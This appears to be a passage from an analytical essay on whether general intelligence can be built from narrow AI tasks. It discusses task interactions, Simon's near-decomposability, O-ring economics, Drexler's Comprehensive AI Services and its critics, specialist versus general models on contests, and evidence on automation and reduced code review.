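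Tasks can also share a budget of time, money or computing power. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), who model how technology affects the demand for labour, point out that workers reallocate their time. A tool that writes an economist's expense reports therefore also affects her research, by freeing time for it.

The flight and hotel dates have to be compatible. This constraint links the two bookings, even though neither is an input to the other and the traveller can afford any of the four trips.

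Finally, information found during one task can be relevant to another. While comparing rooms, the hotel model might come across a notice that a strike will close the airport on Sunday. The notice doesn't help with choosing a room, but it has to be passed to the flight model. Engineers can often specify the hand-offs, budgets and constraints before any work begins. They can't specify which information will be relevant to which task, because a notice on a hotel's website might affect the flight, the meeting, the traveller's insurance or none of these.

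Telephone switching shows that a task with a simple input and output can be hard to separate from the work around it. The input is a request for a number, and the output is a connection. Inventors had built machines to do this by the 1880s, but AT&T started to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to links between call switching and nearly every other activity in the business. They say automation began only after AT&T had adapted the firm and the new machinery to each other.

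### Counting the interactions

Let V(S) be the value of doing a set S of tasks together, with a value of zero if S is empty. One can always write V(S) as a sum over the subsets T of S:

V(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} m(T)

For a single task a, m({a}) is V({a}), the value of doing a alone. For a pair, m({a, b}) = V({a, b}) − V({a}) − V({b}), which is how much more or less the pair is worth than the two tasks separately. For a larger set, m(T) is what remains of V(T) after subtracting the m of every smaller subset. Treating the tasks separately means adding up the single-task terms and ignoring the rest. That sum equals V(S) for every set of tasks S only if m(T) is zero whenever T has two or more members.

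In the trip example, costs are negative values. Choosing the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel separately gives V({flight}) = −80, V({hotel}) = −200 and V({flight, hotel}) = −370, so m({flight, hotel}) = −90, the cost of the Sunday night. Choosing the Monday flight and the Monday room gives m({flight, hotel}) = −300 + 100 + 200 = 0. Whether two tasks interact can therefore depend on how someone does them.

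With 20 tasks there are 190 pairs and 2^20 − 21 = 1,048,555 subsets of two or more. Checking only the pairs can miss interactions among larger sets. Suppose three jobs are worth 1 each and cost 40 each, and the budget is 100. The budget covers any two, which are worth 2 together, so every pair has an interaction of zero. All three would cost 120, so the most that can be achieved with the three is still 2, and m for the set of three is 2 − 3 = −1.

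The problem is less difficult than the number of possible interactions suggests, though, because one rule can determine many interaction terms. In the budget example, the rule that total spending must not exceed 100 determines all of them, whether there are three jobs or three hundred.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses a puzzle that illustrates the same point. Someone cuts two red squares from opposite corners of a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 that remain. Laying ten dominoes is easy, but covering the whole board is impossible, because every domino covers one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. The obstacle involves all 31 dominoes at once, yet someone who thinks of counting colours can prove the task impossible with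 a single line of reasoning.

An interaction can also exist without changing the best choice. If the Sunday night without a room cost 15 instead of 90, the two separately cheapest choices would total 295, which is less than any other trip. The interaction would be −15, and ignoring it would only make the expected bill wrong by 15. In this example, choosing separately fails to find the cheapest trip only if the night costs more than 20.

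### Nearly independent parts

One reply to the critics is that most interactions are weak or absent. The classic statement of this view is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which identifies near-decomposability as one of the properties that very different kinds of complex systems have in common. The essay *Complex systems* (2011) defines a system as decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts, and as nearly decomposable if the parts affect one another, but only slightly relative to the workings of the whole.

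In such a system, interactions within a part are stronger than those between parts, so each part behaves almost independently in the short run. A standard example is heat in an office building, where a heater warms its own room within minutes but takes hours to affect the room next door. One can ignore the other rooms when predicting a room's temperature ten minutes ahead, but not when predicting it a week ahead, although their average temperature may then be all one needs to know about them.

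Simon expects such systems to be common because complex things built from stable parts have had time to evolve, while most others have not. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of his paper, retells the parable of two watchmakers he uses to explain this. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies and then joins them, while Tempus works from loose parts and has to start the whole watch again whenever someone interrupts him. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, Hora's sub-assemblies have ten pieces each, and there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each piece. Hora completes a sub-assembly in about 90% of his attempts (0.99^10), and Tempus completes a watch in about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000).

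Near-decomposability greatly reduces the number of interactions to consider. If 20 tasks fall into five groups of four, and tasks interact only within their group, the number of interaction terms falls from 1,048,555 to 5 × 11 = 55, which an engineer could examine in a day.

But the parable is about how things come to exist, so it gives less reason to think that the problems people face divide as neatly as a watch does. Weak interactions can also add up. With the same five groups, 160 pairs of tasks are split between groups. If every task is worth 1 by itself and each of those pairs loses only 0.05, the total loss is 8 out of 20. A division therefore loses little only if the interactions it ignores are small in total, which depends on where the problem is divided. A travel firm will find strong interactions between its departments if it separates flights from hotels, but perhaps almost none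 if it separates trips to Paris from trips to Rome.

Mistakes and skills also compound more in some kinds of work than in others. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts jobs in which different workers' skills strongly reinforce each other with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. Splitting work into separate tasks is much safer in foolproof jobs.

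### When every task has to succeed

The O-ring is the part that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because its operators launched it at a temperature at which this one malfunctioned. In Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, expected production is

E(y) = k^α · (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n) · n · B

where n is the number of tasks, k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if every task goes perfectly. The quality q_i is the share of the product's maximum value that it can be expected to keep after a worker has done task i. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

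Because the qualities multiply, the value of improving one task depends on how well the others are done. With two tasks, raising the first from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the product if the second is at 0.5, but 0.09 if the second is at 0.9. Kremer uses this to explain why firms tend to employ workers of similar skill together. Firms also can't make up for low quality by hiring more workers, such as two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

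If the output is worthless until all n tasks are complete, V(S) is zero for every incomplete set, and the entire value is in the m term for the full set. Even in this case, which seems the worst possible one for treating tasks separately, specialists who knew nothing of one another could each just do their own task as well as possible if quality took no time or money. This is because a product of positive numbers is largest when each factor is as large as possible. The interaction changes what the specialists should do only when quality takes time or money, because someone then has to decide where to spend it.

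*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, when a machine can take over some of the tasks at a given quality. Suppose there are three tasks and 12 hours, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1. With four hours per task, the product is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.3, the worker has six hours for each of the others, and the product is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108. The machine is worse than the worker at that task, but using it raises the product's value by more than two thirds. Giving a second task to an equally good machine would lower the value to 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09.

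Whether to automate one task therefore depends on which others a machine already does. Common measures of a job's exposure to automation add up scores for separate tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when the tasks complement each other, these measures overstate how much work people will lose. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for a general audience, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and has more attention for difficult diagnoses. He still thinks a list of exposed tasks is the right place to start, but he objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing the tasks off one by one.

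Tasks also interact because work has to be checked. Suppose finding the data takes the data scientist 10 minutes by hand, and checking data that an AI system had found would take her 15. If this were the only step, she should do it herself. But if an AI already builds the analysis and drafts the report, she checks only the report. Letting the AI find the data as well requires no extra check, but makes it more likely that the AI will have to start again. If that adds four minutes to her work on average, it is still less than the 10 she would spend finding the data, so the AI should do all three steps. Demirer and colleagues call such an unbroken run of AI steps a chain, and conclude that giving each step to whoever does it better can be a mistake. They assume that checking the report takes the same effort however many of the earlier steps the AI did. This may be too optimistic, because it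 can be hard to tell from a polished report that its data came from the wrong place.

They also looked for chains in American occupations, combining a database of work steps with records of what people use Anthropic's AI models for. The steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps, so the evidence depends on how well it guessed the order in which people do them.

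### Twenty steps at 95%

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small improvement in every step can thus turn a system that usually fails into one that usually works, while scores on the separate steps barely change.

Without assuming that the steps fail independently, we can infer even less about the whole task from their separate scores. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. It succeeds 95% of the time if all the steps fail on the same difficult 5% of cases, and never if each step fails on a different 5%, because every case then contains one failure. This is a serious problem for the measurement claim, at least where generality includes doing long jobs.

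As with LeCun's calculation for language models, the result changes if the system can recover from errors. How much recovery helps depends on when an error is detected and how much of the work it spoils. If every error is eventually detected, and someone keeps trying until all 20 steps have succeeded, the average amount of work at 95% reliability is as follows.

| When an error comes to light | Where work resumes | Average number of steps |
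|---|---|---|
| After the last step | At the first step | 56 |
| At once | At the first step | 36 |
| At once | At the failed step | 21 |

In a variant of Kremer's model, as in the middle row, workers notice mistakes before anyone wastes more effort on a ruined product. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable.

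Even imperfect checks help. Suppose a check catches four out of five errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8% of the time, and all 20 succeed 79% of the time. This considerably weakens the argument from chained errors, but checking also creates new links between the tasks, since some mistakes become visible only several steps later. The data scientist may realise that she has the wrong data only when the report makes no sense, and she then has to work out which earlier step caused the problem. Other mistakes, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, can't be fixed by trying again.

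### When anything one knows might matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception divides into parts with known links, but that some of the mind's other work does not. He held that low-level sensory systems and language are modular, or "informationally encapsulated" from the central systems that form beliefs and make decisions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes him as saying that a perceptual system can use "considerably less than the organism may know." Optical illusions are good evidence for this. For example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

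Forming beliefs is different. Fodor took science as his model and described two properties of how scientists confirm hypotheses. Confirmation is isotropic, meaning that anything a scientist already knows might turn out to be relevant. For example, botany can bear on astronomy because tree rings preserve traces of ancient solar storms. Confirmation is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as its overall simplicity, which no single belief has.

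When thinking is divided into tasks, isotropy means that any interaction might matter and nobody knows in advance which ones do. The Quinean property means that some interactions involve everything at once. Fodor drew a pessimistic conclusion. Rey's (2018) memoir of Fodor lists scepticism about a computational theory of central cognition among his main proposals.

Fodor connected this difficulty with the frame problem in AI, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to make clear what the action leaves unchanged. For example, painting a door changes its colour but not its position. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, covering every combination could take up to 100,000 statements. Logicians have since found ways to do this with far fewer statements. Philosophers use the name for the broader problem of how a thinker finds the beliefs that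 new information affects without going through all of them. For someone with a million beliefs, considering every pair would mean considering about 500 billion pairs.

Ngo's example of a chief executive shows this in practice. A late delivery matters to the purchasing department, but it may matter more to the bank, because missed sales could break the terms of a loan. Without the loan, the firm may not be able to afford the engineer it hoped to hire. A system trained only on purchasing could handle the delivery well and never report it to anyone. Adding a rule about deliveries and loans would not solve the problem, because next month the important connection will be between two other things.

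Fodor's argument has a gap, however. Isotropy means that any belief could be relevant, but it doesn't follow that a thinker must consult them all. The links between botany and astronomy took many researchers a long time to find, and individuals constantly overlook relevant facts. Peter Carruthers and other defenders of a thoroughly modular mind have replied that specialised mechanisms and quick rules of thumb usually find enough of what matters. If this is right, people have general intelligence without having solved the frame problem, and an artificial system would not have to solve it either.

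Fodor's pessimism about computation also seems too strong after the success of language models. These models use an operation called attention, which lets the processing of each token draw on all the earlier ones. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 500,000 comparisons each time the model applies it. A strike notice in the middle of a hotel's web page can therefore affect the choice of a flight without anyone having listed that connection, although the model may still miss it. But this answer to Fodor does little to support the reduction of general intelligence to narrow tasks, because it gives a single system all the information instead of dividing it among specialists.

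### Can integration be one more task?

A defender of the reduction can answer that coordinating the other tasks is just another task, with inputs, outputs and a score, and that engineers should build one more specialist for it. This works very well for the trip. The flight model outputs both fares, the hotel model outputs both prices, and a third narrow program totals the four combinations, including the 90 where it applies, and picks the cheapest.

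The integrator works only because the two models now pass on more information than they did before. If each model passed on only its top choice, the Sunday flight for 80 and the Monday room for 200, no integrator could recover the trip for 300. Dividing a problem well therefore means deciding what information the parts exchange as well as what each part does.

This approach can still work for larger problems. Twenty tasks with two options each have 2^20, or about a million, combinations, and the number doubles with every further task. But when the structure is known, a program can often avoid trying them all. For example, the number of ways to divide a job of m steps between people and AI also grows exponentially, but Demirer and colleagues show how to find the best one, for a job with fixed boundaries, in a number of operations that grows as m². They use dynamic programming, which solves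 short stretches of the job first and reuses the results. An integrator of this kind is a narrow system that works well.

The strike notice is harder to handle. If the hotel model passes on everything it reads, the integrator has to interpret all of it, and dividing the work has saved little. If the hotel model passes on only what matters, it has to take flights, meetings and insurance into account, so it is no longer just a hotel model. Either way, the system still needs generality, whether in the integrator or in the specialist models. Integration can be called a task, since "read any report from any specialist and decide what to do" formally defines a mapping, but it is not a narrow task, for much the same reason that "learn whatever task comes next" isn't one.

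The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues that nobody can list these situations in advance because they are combinations of pieces from an almost infinite stock, so a system has to combine its models of the pieces when the need arises. The first person to tie a rock to a stick had to see what the two could do together. An integrator limited to the combinations its designers foresaw would have missed this.

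Sometimes the people who set up the problem do the part that requires general intelligence. Roitblat describes how a researcher named Kharagorgiev tried to solve Bongard problems, puzzles where the solver must say what six drawings have in common that six others lack. Kharagorgiev first trained a network on a million pictures built from 24 basic drawing units, and turned the open question into a choice between two images. The network did fairly well. Roitblat gives most of the credit to Kharagorgiev, who had decided how to represent the problem and what would count as an answer. Similarly, the little program that plans the trip works because someone realised that arrival dates matter to hotels. But Roitblat goes too far when he lists adjusting parameters as the machine's only contribution, because those parameters can encode connections that no designer thought of.

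Moving the generality into one part can still be worthwhile. A building contractor can coordinate electricians and plumbers without being able to do their work. Similarly, a general integrator might be smaller and easier to check than a system that does everything itself. Drexler proposed building intelligent systems this way in Comprehensive AI Services, but we can't tell whether engineers could do it just by reasoning about how tasks interact.

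### Where the argument applies

The argument from interactions doesn't count against the behaviour claim. A list of what a general system does can cover the interaction between booking a flight and booking a room by including "arrange the whole trip" as a separate task, with both bookings as its output. Such a list can get very long, since 20 tasks have more than a million possible combinations, and many of its entries are no longer narrow. The argument doesn't settle the mechanism claim either, because a mind that handles interactions well might use one process for everything or consist of nearly independent parts with good connections between them.

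Whether the construction claim holds depends largely on the job. Splitting a job into separate parts loses little if the interactions between them are too small to change the best choice. It also loses little if the designers know the important links in advance, the links stay the same, and each part reports enough for an integrator to use them. Travel booking mostly meets these conditions, and so does much of manufacturing, where firms have spent decades arranging the work to meet them. The argument succeeds where important links emerge only during the work, as they do for a chief executive or a detective. Some part of the system must then recognise, without being told, that a fact from one task matters to another, and no collection of parts that each handle only their own task can do that.

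## Could separately built AI services add up to a general system?

A system made only of narrow parts could include parts that build and coordinate the others. Drexler develops this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), under the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He argues that a growing collection of services could do everything a single self-improving agent could do, so nobody would need to build the agent. He was arguing against the view, common in AI safety research at the time, that general AI would arrive as such an agent.

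### How Comprehensive AI Services would work

Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within limits on its results, resources and time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then done. The limits apply to what the system does, not to what it knows. A system that translates chemistry papers would do better if it knew chemistry, and Drexler is happy for it to know history, psychology and engineering too.

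Services can use other services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, route planning, speech recognition and something that works out what the passengers mean. Drexler thinks engineers build such systems by joining parts they already have. In his view, people find the idea unnatural because they imagine a single all-purpose mind and then try to divide it into parts.

Services can also build new services. If a client wants something that no existing service provides, one service interprets the request, another proposes designs, and others ask for clarification and build, test, monitor and upgrade the new system. When Drexler wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs, but people still had to define the range of designs to search. He expected the field to depend on human insight for some time.

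This arrangement separates learning from performing. A person who learns French also does the speaking, but a training process can produce a translator that does no further learning. The separation lets developers pool experience. A hazard that a single car would meet once in a thousand years turns up about once a year in a fleet of a thousand, and the developers can then update every car.

Drexler argues that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI because services could have any skill that a general agent has. If the agent had a skill from the start, engineers could have built a service with that skill. If it learned the skill, the development services could use the same learning method to produce a service that has it. In Drexler's view, anyone who thinks an AGI could do more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible.

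The argument is sound, but Drexler's model supports the construction claim only if development and coordination themselves break down into narrow parts. Building whatever service is needed next is no more a narrow task than learning whatever task comes next. Drexler more or less accepts this, since he describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He still expects development and coordination to break down into narrow parts, because choosing a network design, selecting a training algorithm and testing the result are separate jobs. His critics mostly doubt that this could be done well enough to compete with a single system.

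### Finding the right service

Drexler's most concrete proposal for integrating AI services is a way to match tasks to them. Neural networks often represent an image, a sentence or a product as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests giving tasks and services embeddings in the same space. A common measure of closeness between a task q and a service k is cosine similarity, (q · k) / (|q| |k|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

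For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a task involves text and one for how much it involves images. Reading a shop sign in a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.6 to a translation service at (1, 0), 0.8 to a face recogniser at (0, 1), and 0.96 to a document scanner at (0.8, 0.6), so the system would send the photograph to the scanner. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, and Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds.

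He pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of the space of tasks. A request that falls into a gap between tiles passes to a development service, which is a much larger tile but is slower and uses more resources the first time, because it has to train a system for the task. Research services, which are broader and slower still, back up the development service.

This is a plausible way to choose a service, but choosing is the easier part of integration. A request to book a room matches the hotel model, but matching them wouldn't pass the strike notice on the hotel's website to the flight model. Drexler includes a service that coordinates the others and gives the client a seamless interface. He says little about how it would work, except to argue that coordinating work overlaps only slightly with doing it. For instance, someone who manages a chemical plant needs only some of what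 its chemists and accountants know. That is often true, but less so when something unexpected happens.

He also cites as evidence a neural translation system that Google researchers published in 2017. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of meaning and grammar without anyone assigning their roles. But the managing component and the experts were trained together on the same task, so their division of labour doesn't show that separately built systems could be combined.

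### Would the services merge?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He agrees that services will probably take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he objects to CAIS as an account of what comes later.

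He argued that many tasks cannot be split up. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding the ideas would interact with a service for writing the essay. He allowed that a general system could have parts, but he thought parts that emerged from training would outcompete parts whose roles and connections people had specified, or could even understand.

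Different tasks also draw on the same abilities. Lawyers and historians both read documents, weigh testimony and write arguments, so building those abilities separately for each profession would be wasteful. If a single system with these shared abilities could also learn new jobs as fast as people do, nobody would need to train a new service for each job, and Ngo says the system would then be an AGI.

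Ngo also expects economic pressure to combine separate systems. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the firm has little reason to keep them. The two systems then become one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Ngo anticipates the reply that the combined system would itself consist of bounded services, and says the disagreement would then be about how well a system divided that way could compete.

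Shah makes a similar point from the history of deep learning. In vision and language, researchers who trained one network from raw input to final output (end-to-end training) did better than those who designed the intermediate stages by hand. He therefore expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build it, though he expected services to come first because structured approaches need less computing power.

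In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train on, and new technologies differ from old ones in the ways that matter. A general reasoner might manage it, but could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah admitted that he couldn't say how to build the service, but suggested that a system might repeatedly break such questions into simpler ones until each was easy to answer. This is a good test case for CAIS because a safe collection of services would need this one, and the usual method of training on collected examples doesn't produce it.

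The economist Robin Hanson was more sympathetic. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he treats the dispute as a question of how large the natural lumps are, where a lump is a set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split up. Economists ask a similar question about firms. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Marx and Engels expected these forces to leave a few giant firms running everything, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. Hanson suspects that people who expect one vast AI system are making the same mistake, and he points out that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

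Hanson is right to compare AI services with firms, but software differs from firms in a way that favours larger units. A firm that wants its best lawyer's judgement in every department has to hire more lawyers, whereas copying a trained network costs almost nothing. Hanson's point that large systems will have internal structure also doesn't answer Ngo, who accepts it. They disagree over whether people will design the boundaries inside a large system, with separate suppliers on each side.

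### One base model, many services

Hanson published his post on 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. Since then, developers have mostly stopped building a new system for each language task. Instead, they pretrain a foundation model once, on a broad mixture of data, and adapt it to many uses by fine-tuning it or describing the task to it. Critics have since often said that CAIS missed this possibility.

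A shared base model saves money only if enough services are built on it. If each of n services costs c to train from scratch, the total is nc. If a base model costs B and each adaptation costs a, the total is B + na, which is lower when n is greater than B / (c − a). With c = 10, B = 500 and a = 1, the shared base is cheaper for 56 or more services. Ten services would cost 100 separately and 510 with a shared base, but a hundred would cost 1,000 separately and 600 with it. Once the base exists, each new service costs 1 instead of 10. Automation could therefore spread quickly after a long and expensive wait, and the few firms that can afford a base model would supply everyone else.

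The criticism is slightly unfair, because Drexler did suggest fine-tuning an existing service when it nearly fits a new task, and he counted reusing a component in many settings as a form of transfer. But he doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would have any compelling advantage, and noted that transfer was difficult even between similar video games. He found it hard to imagine what generalisation by one system could mean across the whole range of human knowledge. Foundation models are evidence against him on this point.

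Much of what Drexler predicted can still hold after this change. A translation company may still want a small model that only translates, because a large general one costs more to run on every sentence. For a job like a chief executive's, the large model may be worth the extra cost. Customers would then see a range of separate services, as Drexler predicted, but the services would be derived from the same model and would probably share some of its faults. They would therefore not be evidence that *separately* built parts add up to a general system.

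Foundation models have also started to do some of the development work. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its general model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Kirgis and colleagues note that the claim does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model. If the claim is right, AI is helping to build AI services, but a general system is doing work that Drexler hoped to divide among narrower ones.

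### Specialists and general models compared

Three fields have a specialised system with a well-documented score. In two of them a general model has since done better.

| Field | Specialised system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 (2020): median score of 92.4 out of 100 | No comparable result |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024): 28 of 42 points | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025): 35 of 42 points each |
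| Competitive programming | o1-ioi (2024): rating of 2214 | o3 (2025): rating of 2724 |

AlphaFold 2 became known in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It scored 92.4 out of 100, on a scale that roughly reflects how much of each protein the prediction puts in the right place. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence together with related sequences from other species, because positions that change together during evolution often touch. As far as published results show, no general language model predicts structures this accurately by itself, but general models can call AlphaFold as a tool.

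Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in January 2024. The best earlier program had solved 10. A language model proposed extra points and lines, and a deduction program worked out what followed. That July, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

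A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google had, however, prepared its model for olympiad problems by training it on a selection of good solutions and giving it advice on how to approach them, while OpenAI said it had used no method specific to the contest. The scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024 because the problems were different. Aristotle, Harmonic's specialist system for formal mathematics, also solved five of the six, with proofs that a computer could check. In January 2026 a user combined Aristotle with the general model GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one of Paul Erdős's open problems.

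Programming offers the clearest comparison because the same company built both the specialized system and the general one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI started with o1, a general reasoning model rated 1673 on the contest site Codeforces, and gave it more reinforcement learning on programming. OpenAI also designed a contest procedure in which the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones and used tests to choose which to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, reached a rating of 2214. A later general model, o3, reached 2724 without the procedure. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored about 396, which was enough for a gold medal.

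One detail of the paper supports Ngo and Shah. The researchers noticed that o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. It had learned a form of checking that engineers had designed by hand for its predecessor. But o3 was also newer and had far more training, so generality may not be why it won. Within one generation, specialising o1 clearly helped. Most likely, specialisation gives a real advantage that the next general model often eliminates.

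General models have kept this lead in programming. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. OpenAI said it had not trained any of the models specifically for the contest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that, by April 2026, attributed about 90% of its proposed code changes to AI. Its developers used Claude Code, which runs Anthropic's general models, more than any other tool. By August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues could list several evaluations in which AI agents had beaten expert humans at narrow research tasks, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient.

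Specialist models still lead on problems that are hard to learn from text. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures, and text about proteins doesn't supply those measurements. A small model that does one thing can also be cheaper to run millions of times. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, the problems and solutions are already text, a computer can check many of the answers, and general models have trained on enormous numbers of them. A general model that wins a contest may therefore have trained more for that kind of contest than the specialist did. Its success shows that one system can hold many skills at a high level, but not whether the skills helped one another.

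### When machines do only some of the work

Contests have a clear task and score. In ordinary work, a gain on one task matters only if it improves the final product, and studies of partly automated jobs suggest that much of the gain is lost before that point. There are at least three possible reasons: people may be too slow at the steps they still do, the AI may do one of its own steps badly, or the steps may each succeed but not fit together.

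Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*) found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Slow human steps could explain the whole gap between coding and releases. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and that a rise of 180% means developers write it 2.8 times as fast. The work then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the same people can finish 30% more releases. But the totals would look the same if much of the extra code was poor or unnecessary. Downloads also depend on users, who have no more time to try new software than before. The study therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible for the shortfall.

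He and colleagues could look more closely because they had the records of a single company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. Across 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase would have happened anyway. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests.

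Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were so many more pull requests, the number of such reviews still rose by roughly two thirds, about as fast as the number of reviewers, so people were apparently reviewing at their old pace.

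This is good evidence for slow human steps. If the AI wrote bad code, we would expect more changes to be withdrawn afterwards, but the share withdrawn stayed flat. That is only a rough measure of quality, though, and a company that checks less may also notice fewer problems. The researchers found one possible sign of interactions. AI use raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. Interactions could explain the difference, because a change in one part of old software often affects distant parts. But the newer collections also use more modern technology, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations.

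Other organisations also review some code less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If people notice conflicts between changes mainly during review, then removing review may cause integration failures that a count of completed pull requests would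 not reveal.

Kirgis and colleagues removed nearly all the human steps. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

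The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Most collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Human delays can't explain the rejections either, since people intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

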